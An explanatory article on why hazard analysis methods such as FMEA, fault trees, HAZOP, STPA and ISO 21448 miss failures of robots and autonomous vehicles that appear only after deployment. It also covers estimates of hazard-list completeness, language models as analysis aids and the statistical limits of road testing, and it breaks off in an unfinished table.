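# Failures of robots and autonomous vehicles that appear only after deployment, and why earlier hazard analysis misses them

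## What hazard analysis does before a system is released

Before releasing a robot or driverless vehicle, engineers use hazard analysis to systematically list the ways it could do harm, find their causes, judge their risk and set safeguards. Some of the methods date from the middle of the twentieth century. Yet some hazards appear only once the machine is in service. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a dozen kinds of safety problem found in vehicles already on the road. In one case, a robotaxi ran into the back half of an articulated bus because its tracking software had followed the front half and ignored the rest. In another, a vehicle dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape down a street. Neither account suggests that a part had broken. What the methods use as input and what they can produce help explain how competent engineers miss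 such situations.

### Basic terms

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, a driverless vehicle or a drone. Researchers have not settled on one definition. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Physical AI* (2026), requires a closed loop in which the system perceives physical conditions, keeps some representation of what its actions will lead to, acts through a physical interface and uses feedback to correct itself. This definition can include a city's adaptive traffic lights, which have no body, but it excludes a robot that exists only in simulation, which researchers would count as "embodied AI".

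*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that, together with particular worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. In its example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries the material towards a city is not, because no engineer controls the wind. A worn brake can cause a hazard but is not itself one. ISO 26262, the international standard for failures of vehicle electronics, defines hazards more narrowly, as those caused by malfunction. Koopman and Widen point out that this implies a vehicle is safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

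An incident is an event in service that caused harm or exposed a hazard, and it does not have to involve a collision. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these cases led to an injury, but delaying a fire engine carries a risk.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that engineers design a system to work in. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, this is often a software update or a limit on where the vehicles may drive. One recall in the United States concerned a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The regulator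 treated this behaviour as a defect even though the maker had programmed it intentionally.

### The warehouse robot

The methods are easiest to compare on a single machine. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), by the head of a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, describes a robot that carries stock between storage and picking stations, day and night, among people on foot. The robot travels at up to 2.0 metres per second. A lidar (a laser range sensor) scans all around it 30 times a second, a depth camera faces forward, and a neural network combines their data. The robot must always stay farther from a person than its braking distance. Its speed limit is 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within one metre.

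These figures describe a proposed design and were not recorded in service. Negri analysed the robot with STPA, one of the methods explained below. Engineers could also use failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees or HAZOP.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. Engineers list the components, list the ways each can fail, and trace the causes and effects of every failure. According to Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a first version appeared in 1949 as a procedure for weapons systems. A common variant adds a ranking that combines severity with probability. What goes in is a parts list and some knowledge of how the parts break. What comes out is a worksheet, and for the warehouse robot one line of it might read:

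| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Probability | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | No range data | Loose connector | Robot does not detect a worker approaching from the side and does not stop | Catastrophic | Low | Very high |

FMEA is good at finding single part failures that have serious consequences. It considers failures one at a time, so it leaves out harm that occurs only when two failures combine. It also leaves out harm that occurs when nothing has failed. For example, a lidar may detect a worker, but the neural network may label the worker as a shelf. The FMEA table includes this event only if somebody thinks to count a wrong label as a failure of the network.

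### Fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis, engineers work in the opposite direction, from one event they want to prevent down to the failures that could cause it. They join these failures with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, out of concern about accidental launch. The inputs are the unwanted event and a working knowledge of the system, and the output is the tree. Engineers use it to identify the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event.

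For the robot, take the event "does not stop for a worker straight ahead". A very small tree might yield two minimal cut sets:

- the brake fails
- the lidar fails AND the camera fails

If the failures are independent and rare, the probability of the event is roughly b + (l × c), where b, l and c are the probabilities that the brake, the lidar and the camera fail. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a shift. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 100 million, which looks negligible. But if one lidar failure in ten comes from a power fault that also disables the camera, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Engineers made this kind of mistake with the Space Shuttle's booster seals. They treated the primary and backup seals as independent, but cold weather affected both in the 1986 Challenger accident.

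Fault trees show the combinations of failures that FMEA leaves out, but they do not ensure that the analysis is complete. Another method has to supply the event at the top, and engineers fill in the branches from experience, with no rule for knowing when they have finished. Thomas gives a real example of a partial tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It includes the case in which no alert appears on the air traffic controller's screen, but omits the case in which the alert appears and the controller does not notice it.

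### HAZOP

HAZOP, a hazard and operability study, dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. Analysts look for deviations from what the designers intended, whether or not anything has broken. They combine each parameter of the design with a short list of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before, after. For example, combining "flow" with "reverse" means a product running backwards through a pipe. For each combination that makes sense, the analysts record causes, consequences and safeguards.

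A robot does not have flows and pressures in this sense, so *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the guide words to diagrams of what the robot and the person do together. The diagrams show the conditions that must hold for a task, the messages and physical contacts between the two, and the robot's operating modes. One of Guiochet's cases is a robotic walking frame that helps patients stand up. Combining the condition "the robot is in front of the patient" with the guide word "no" gives a deviation in which the frame is out of position when the patient tries to stand, so the patient may fall. That one task has nine conditions, which combine with six guide words to give 54 deviations to consider.

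A line for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Element | Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Possible cause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Late | Command reaches the wheels later than intended | Robot stops too close to the worker, or hits the worker | Slow image processing in a crowded aisle | Set a maximum delay; slow down when the delay grows |

HAZOP is well suited to finding errors of timing, order and degree. At full speed the robot travels 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay can be hazardous when no component has failed. The work is tedious but manageable. For a mobile factory robot with an arm, working near people, one analyst considered 1,694 deviations and identified 21 hazards in less than half a person-month. The study also produces a list of hypotheses the analyst had to make, which domain experts must confirm. Guiochet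 does not claim that the result is complete and says that no single technique finds every hazard.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rests on a different idea of what an accident is. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that traditional methods assume accidents come from component failure. In Leveson's view the assumption held for fairly simple electromechanical machines and does not hold for systems full of software, where parts that all work correctly can interact dangerously. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

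1. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For Negri the gravest loss is the injury or death of a worker, and one hazard is a robot in contact with a person or very close to one.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and on what feedback. In the warehouse a human operator stands above the navigation software, which in turn commands the wheels.
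3. They take each command and work out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the command is missing; it is present when it should not be; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. They look for the ways each unsafe command could come about.

One line from the third step of Negri's analysis can be paraphrased as "the motion controller does not give the stop command while a person is within braking distance." The line has to include the person's presence because a missing stop command is harmless in an empty aisle.

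In the fourth step, the analysis begins to find problems other than broken parts. In one of Negri's scenarios, a second robot passes and blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, just as a person steps into the blind spot. In another, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the network's training data. In a third, fifteen people and eight other robots crowd the scene, and the total reaction time reaches 116 milliseconds, above the target of 100 for nearly all stops, even though every component stays within its own specification.

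A drawback of STPA is the volume of its output. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that analyzing a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found more than the older methods in every comparison, but they developed and promote it, and their claim depends on the experiments behind it.

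### ISO 21448 and the four areas

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise when no component is broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a case that shows why a separate standard is needed. A perception module can get the lowest rating under ISO 26262, which requires only ordinary quality management, and still miss objects on the road while all its hardware works.

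*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard clause by clause. Engineers start with a specification of what the vehicle should do and use it to identify hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. They then search for "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance, and for the "triggering conditions" that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, such as fog that obscures a camera's view. They change the design where they must, and they test. The result is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

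Analysts need a numerical limit to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For automatic emergency braking, the hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. The standard's example bases the limit on the average distance that human drivers cover between such collisions, B = M / A, where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. If a country's vehicles covered 600 billion kilometres and had 300,000 rear-end collisions, B would be 2 million kilometres, and the system could brake wrongly at most once every 2 million kilometres.

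The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the four resulting areas. The warehouse examples here are analogies, since the standard covers only road vehicles.

| Area | Scenario | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
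| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A worker crosses a well-lit, open aisle and the robot stops |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A passing robot hides a worker, and the engineers have recorded the problem |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Yellow vests, before anyone has thought of them |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An arrangement of pallets that nobody has considered and that the robot handles well |

The aim is to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and unknown hazardous ones (area 3). Redesign can make a known hazardous scenario safe, which moves it from area 2 to area 1. Area 3 is harder because engineers must first discover what is in it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that builds layouts with blocked views, clutter or narrow passages, runs a navigation system through them in a simulator, and flags each layout in which the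 system breaches a safety limit. Flagged scenarios are no longer unknown, but nobody can count how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. Koopman and Widen object that the standard still presumes engineers can learn enough before release, though it does require them to keep monitoring the vehicle afterwards.

### What the methods take for granted

All five methods work on a description of the system, such as a parts list, a set of diagrams or a specification, and the results hold only for a machine that matches it. Negri makes a similar complaint about the classical machine-safety standards, which assume that designers can fully specify a machine's behaviour and list its possible faults, and that engineers validate it once. In Negri's view, none of these assumptions holds for a fleet of a million robots that run on machine learning.

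Hazard analysis also needs a description of the environment. The warehouse robot's operational design domain specifies lighting of 1,000 to 10,000 lux from fluorescent and LED lamps, but not the colour of the light. In one of Negri's scenarios, a gradual shift in colour from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin reduces the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. Accuracy could fall this far while the warehouse stayed within the stated conditions.

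Analysts also need a list of the system's functions. They apply guide words to tasks and STPA to commands. For a robot that accepts any request in plain language, they have no complete list of either.

The methods treat human behaviour differently. A fault tree reduces a person's behaviour to an event that either happens or does not. HAZOP and STPA handle it better, and Leveson and Thomas explicitly warn analysts not to assume that operators will perform as expected. But analysts still have to decide which people to include in the diagram and what those people would ordinarily do. If they leave out a contractor who visits twice a year, applying the guide words will not reveal that contractor's unusual behaviour.

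### Three ways a hazard escapes

An unlisted hazard is one the analysis never named. Leveson and Thomas recount a test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as planned. An antenna was in the missile's path, so the software substituted a live missile that was in a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could do this.

Engineers sometimes identify a hazard but discount it because they judge it too unlikely or too mild to need more protection. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Every method that ranks risks allows engineers to discount hazards. ISO 21448 also lets them set a behaviour aside if each hazard it could lead to is generally controllable or harmless. They are usually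 right to do so. In Guiochet's study of the walking frame, one entry covers the robot failing to help because it misjudges its battery charge. The study lists the effect as a confused patient, rates the severity "none", and makes no recommendation. That seems reasonable as long as the patient does not try to stand up alone.

A failed safeguard is one that was designed for a known hazard but did not work in service. The designers of the same aircraft had foreseen smoke from a faulty battery and provided valves to direct it out of the cabin. But the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system, so the valves could not move. This is why Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists.

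The sorting depends on how finely one describes a hazard. STPA favours a short list, usually no more than seven to ten hazards for a whole system. "Robot too close to a person" would then cover nearly everything that could happen in the warehouse, and almost nothing would count as unlisted. The categories are useful only when the description includes the circumstances, as in "robot keeps moving because it has not recognised a worker in a yellow vest". Applying them also requires knowing what the engineers wrote down. Koopman and Widen worked mainly from press reports and regulators' files, which often don't show whether a company missed a hazard or dismissed it.

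None of the three labels means that a hazard was unforeseeable. Koopman and Widen's cases include a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to portray this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The exact sequence was unusual, but an analyst who applied the third step of STPA to the command "pull over" would have to ask when giving it is dangerous, and "when someone is under the vehicle" is a plausible answer. Hindsight makes such answers look easier to find than they were, and no technique finds every hazard, so missing one does not prove carelessness. Whether a hazard was foreseeable depends on what people knew at the time and what a reasonable search would have found. For example, Koopman and Widen described in 2024 how a network with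 too few people in yellow clothing in its training data might fail to recognise a construction worker as a person, and Negri listed yellow vests as a cause in 2026. A manufacturer whose robot now fails in this way can hardly call the failure unforeseeable, even if it has never seen it happen before.

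## How complete hazard lists prove to be

Judging whether a reasonable search would have found a hazard requires knowing how much such searches usually find. Few researchers have tried to measure this, because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check an analysis against. Those who have tried compare one list with another, or occasionally with accident reports.

### An experiment with three methods

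*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than the older methods. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 master's and five bachelor's. They knew something about embedded software but rated their own experience of safety analysis as low.

The researchers split the 21 participants at random into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three control systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. It used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, and the groups rotated so that each method was used once on each system. For each method, a group had two hours of training and two hours to apply it. The group then merged its members' notes into one list of safety requirements for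 the software.

| Method | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, but it took 28 minutes (about a third) longer than fault trees and 22 minutes longer than FMEA. All these differences were statistically significant.

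The three shares of requirements add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of what the groups reported between them. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them "recall", which could mislead readers because the term normally means the share of everything there is to find. Each method would have scored 33 per cent whether all three had found every requirement or all three had found only the same tenth of them. We can therefore use the experiment to rank the methods, but not to work out how much any of them missed.

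The ranking is based on nine lists, each written by a group of beginners. The Stuttgart researchers also had some stake in STPA, since one member of their group was developing software for it. The ranking therefore offers modest support for Leveson and Thomas.

A hazard count from a single team is even harder to interpret. Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, identified 22 hazards in a car's forward collision avoidance system and rated 16 of them catastrophic. They suggested that STPA may help analysts with limited experience find a complete set of catastrophic hazards. They had no second list to compare with theirs, so the count doesn't show what share of the catastrophic hazards they found.

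### Two companies and one system

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, compares the hazard lists of two companies competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety tasks. An independent safety auditor compared the two lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again at the end.

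| | Company A | Company B | On both lists | Different hazards in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

At the halfway point, Company B lacked 23 of the 56 hazards and Company A lacked 11. These figures exclude some optional features that the ministry later dropped. By the end, the gaps had shrunk to five and six. The omissions included mundane hazards. One company left out excessive vibration, and the other left out inadequate ventilation. Differences between the two designs explained part of the gap, but the ministry still warned the winning company about hazards it might have missed.

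Matching the lists took judgement. For example, one company listed "human error" where the other separately listed a stressful working environment, poor training and poor technical manuals. Caseley and colleagues attribute the improvement to the analysis maturing. Since two different auditors did the matching, some of the improvement could also come from one auditor accepting matches more generously.

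The companies gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards that both had listed. In two cases, one company rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. There was often a good reason for the difference, such as one design using more toxic materials, but someone who read only one list would not have known that the rating was in doubt.

Caseley and colleagues also summarise Suokas's earlier comparisons of methods in industry. Suokas measured what share of all the findings in an experiment came from a single analyst or team. For HAZOP, this share reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and it fell as low as 50 per cent when the count included the events and conditions that lead to accidents. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas also checked HAZOP results against accident reports, and they included 71 per cent of the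 hazards in those reports.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two hazard lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both lists missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, tag and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch have tags.

Call the unknown total number of hazards N. One team finds n1 of them, another finds n2, and m are on both lists. If the teams work independently, the second team should find the same fraction of the first team's hazards as it finds of all hazards, so m / n1 = n2 / N. Rearranged, this is:

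N = n1 × n2 / m

In a made-up example, one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are presumably half of the total, which gives 60. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so an estimated 10 are on neither list.

For the two defence companies, the halfway lists give an estimated total of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards. Together they had found 56, so there were apparently 11 or 12 that neither had found. The final lists give an estimate of 46.9, and the companies had found 46, which suggests that only about one hazard was still missing and that each company had found more than 85 per cent. Caseley and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early in a project.

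That conclusion depends on the teams being independent, but teams with the same training have learned to look for the same things, so they tend to find and overlook the same hazards. The overlap m is then larger than expected by chance, and because the formula divides by m, the estimated total is too low.

The error can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has 100 hazards. Fifty are of a familiar kind, and each team finds 80 per cent of them. The other fifty are unfamiliar, and each team finds 10 per cent of them. Each list has 45 hazards, and on average 32.5 are on both. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 hazards in total. The two lists contain 57.5 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that about five are missing, when more than 42 are.

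Caseley and colleagues warn that the method needs independent teams, yet they count the companies' shared standard, similar staff and equal effort as reasons for confidence in their result. These similarities make the comparison between the companies fairer, but they also make it more likely that both overlooked the same hazards.

Analysts across a whole field can overlook the same kind of hazard. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation and left out how developers had collected the data and trained the network. Two teams that followed this practice could agree almost perfectly and still both miss a fault in the training data.

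The estimate can also be too high. If an auditor fails to recognise two descriptions of the same hazard, or if a hazard exists in only one of the designs, m will be too small. But when two similar teams produce lists that match closely, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Why a competent analysis can miss an accident

*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives ten reasons why a competent team might miss an accident. It covers the chemical industry, where a US safety regulation has required process hazard analyses since 1992 at plants that handle highly hazardous materials.

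1. No method can identify every possible accident.
2. The accident lies outside the scope of the study. A study of fires, explosions and toxic releases may leave out falls from ladders.
3. Nobody on the team knows about the cause. Companies choose people who know the particular plant, and they may never have come across an unusual way for equipment to fail.
4. The team considers the accident but does not find it credible, perhaps because the plant has run for years without trouble.
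5. The team considers the accident but does not think it serious. Operators who have often seen a temperature go over its limit without harm may come to accept it, until one day it sets off a runaway reaction.
6. The team overlooks the accident. People get tired and have too many documents to read. They may relax after finding one serious hazard, or assume that two similar pipelines have the same hazards when only one of them has pressure relief.
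7. The accident needs too many events in sequence for the team to imagine it.
8. The plant is too complicated for the team to understand fully.
9. The accident is a variant of one that the team recorded. A barrier can stop a vehicle from rupturing a pipe at ground level, but it does not help if a lift drops something on the pipe.
10. The accident involves a phenomenon that nobody knew about.

Identifying a possible accident helps prevent it only if the team recommends a change, managers agree, engineers finish the work in time, and the new safeguard works.

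A discounted hazard is an accident that the team judged not credible or not serious. The vehicle barrier is closer to a failed safeguard, and most of the other reasons lead to unlisted hazards. Long sequences of events are a particular problem because engineers design plants so that a major accident requires several failures. The worst accidents that remain possible are therefore the hardest for a team to imagine and the easiest to dismiss as unlikely.

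Baybutt, a member of a process safety firm, gives no figures for how often each reason applies. The paper is also partly a defence of analysts against lawyers who might treat a missed accident as negligence. But companies can address some of the reasons, such as tired analysts, a narrow scope or a careless comparison between pipelines, so not every omission is excusable.

### Language models as aids to hazard analysis

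One of Baybutt's examples is a 46-page checklist that would exhaust any team applying it to every part of a plant. Language models do not tire, which is much of their appeal for hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used them to carry out STPA on a simple application built on a chatbot and identified thousands of hazards, from minor and far-fetched ones to some worth addressing.

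*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of a controller, a command and one of STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe. A model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A longer list may be more thorough or just more repetitive. The model also draws up the list of controllers, and if it leaves one out, the tool creates no entries for it.

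Individual entries in a hazard list can receive high ratings. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system. Their raters judged 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. However, 22 of the scenarios concerned hazards from other systems that had been included in the prompt, and the raters approved all 22. One was about a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to aircraft brakes. The braking system was also a published textbook example that the model may have seen in training. The raters judged only what the model had written, so the test doesn't show what it missed.

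Models do less well without human help. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models, and only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid, according to Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026). In an earlier case study of automatic emergency braking, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention, though possibly better than human experts when people designed the process carefully.

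*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Studies that relied mainly on prompting repeatedly reported that the models produced generic or duplicate entries and missed rare hazards. The missed hazards matter most here, because rare hazards are what a team would most want a second analyst to find.

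The largest of these tests concerns risk ratings. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can avoid it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a risk level, from QM (lowest) through A, B and C to D (highest). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested.

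Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for tracing how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event was 0.2. The models tended to leave out circumstances. In one case, the engineers had described a car going downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model's description had a straight road and omitted the distance.

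The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on the final risk level, using a measure that gives each level equal weight. A few simple rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning generally made these ratings worse, and the share of level A, B and C cases that they wrongly put in QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. In practice these would be discounted hazards, which the model describes but then rates as needing no special protection.

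Newer models may score higher, but Wu and colleagues gave the models the malfunction at the start, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a hazard nobody has listed.

Siddique worries more about how a model's draft affects the analyst who reads it. The analyst may adopt the model's criteria for what counts as a hazard, spend most of the time checking the draft's entries, and doubt any hazard missing from it. Managers may also shorten the schedule. In Siddique's example, an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. An analyst who starts from the model's draft finds only about 9 per cent of what the model missed, so together they reach 68 per cent. If the analyst works first and the model then looks for gaps, they reach 90 per cent.

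Siddique assumed all of these inputs rather than measuring them in real safety work. They show that a draft could do harm, and Siddique calls for controlled studies to find out whether it does. Until then, letting the analyst work first seems a sensible precaution. If the analyst and the model work separately, the overlap between their lists could also go into the two-team formula, although a model trained on the same handbooks as the analyst is not very independent. Matching the lists would also need care. Tetteh and colleagues found that comparing entries by shared words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing them by meaning.

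### Why incidents cannot give a success rate

Incidents are evidence of what hazard analysis misses, but they are a seriously limited measure because incident records leave out the hazards that analysts identified and engineers removed before an incident could occur.

Incident records alone do not show what share of a system's hazards an analysis found. Suppose one analysis finds 990 of a system's 1,000 hazards, and another finds ten of a second system's 20. If each missed hazard causes one incident and all the safeguards work, both systems will have ten incidents, although the first analysis found 99 per cent of the hazards and the second found half. Some missed hazards will also be absent from the records because they have not yet caused an incident.

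Adding the company's own hazard list does not solve the problem, because the number of entries depends on how finely the analysts divided the hazards, and some entries would never have led to harm.

Suokas's figure of 71 per cent has a similar weakness. If somebody had already analysed those workplaces and removed the easily found hazards, the accident reports would mostly involve hazards that are hard to find, and HAZOP would look worse than it is.

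The objection is correct about rates, but incidents can still show how a hazard was missed. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath is enough to show that pulling over can cause harm, however many other hazards its engineers had dealt with.

Researchers cannot measure a success rate using only hazards that an earlier analysis missed. Specialists could instead create a realistic robot design with, say, 30 known hazards, including some that arise only when parts that each work correctly interact. Researchers would then randomly assign teams to different methods, with and without a language model, and count how many of the 30 hazards each team found. This would give a true total, but only for hazards the specialists could think of.

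Another way to measure completeness is to use a real system with a long history. New teams would receive the pre-release documents and list the hazards without seeing what happened later. Raters who did not know which team had written which list would compare the lists with every known hazard, whether it was found in the original analysis, in testing or in service. Including the hazards that the original engineers caught would greatly reduce the selection problem. The raters should also record severity, since missing one fatal hazard is worse than missing several trivial ones.

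The teams must not already know the history, which rules out famous robotaxi accidents. The same applies to language models, whose training data may include accounts of an accident. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend unpublished or newly built cases.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a test that goes part of the way toward measuring completeness. A language model writes hazard scenarios with the help of reports to NASA's aviation incident system, and the researchers compare each scenario with the most similar report in a set they held back. This checks whether the scenarios are realistic. To measure how much the model missed, they would have to check whether each held-back report was covered by any scenario.

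## Rare situations and the limits of testing

Testing can reveal hazards that no analyst listed, because a car on the road can meet situations nobody anticipated. This is one reason developers of driverless cars test on public roads with a safety driver before they carry passengers. But even a large test programme covers far fewer miles than the fleet later deployed, and many dangerous situations are too rare to appear during testing.

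### Test miles and fleet miles

If a situation arises on average once in 10 million miles, a test programme of 1 million miles has about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it. The chance of at least one encounter in m miles is 1 − e^(−rm), where r is the rate per mile, and here rm is 0.1. A deployed fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter the situation about once every five weeks.

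| Situation arises once in | Chance of meeting it in 1 million test miles | A fleet driving 2 million miles a week meets it about every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 63% | 3.5 days |
| 10 million miles | 9.5% | 5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 1% | 50 weeks |
| 1 billion miles | 0.1% | 10 years |

The intervals in the last column are based on two million miles of driving a week. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would cut each interval in half.

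The table treats all miles as alike, although driving conditions vary. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, a desert city, and only 8.6 million in Atlanta. A large total may therefore include little driving in heavy rain. Bad weather also affects a whole city at once, so a situation that occurs once every five weeks on average may not occur for a year and then affect ten cars on the same evening.

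### The rule of three

Suppose a test fleet drives n miles and a certain event never happens. The event could still be fairly common, and the test fleet lucky. If the event has a probability p in each mile, the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

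e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

When a test records no events of a given kind, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate at about three divided by the number of miles driven. After 1 million miles without an event, the bound is three per million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week could average six such events a week without contradicting the test.

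Testing for fatal crashes takes far more miles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that test cars would have to drive without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone, before release, that their cars were safe enough. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the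 equivalent test.

At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed the 275 million miles in July 2026. But it drove those miles in service, after the decision to deploy that the figure was supposed to inform. The rule also requires that nobody died. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance grows to 435 million miles. The rule also assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout, but Waymo has changed its software many times.

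Waymo's record on serious injuries is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on average. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of street, or about three crashes compared with an expected 58. Because this figure combines all causes, it can be excellent even if the cars handle a particular situation badly, especially one that has not yet hurt anyone.

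### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

The benefit of more test driving depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, while the second has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer than those in the first.

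| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
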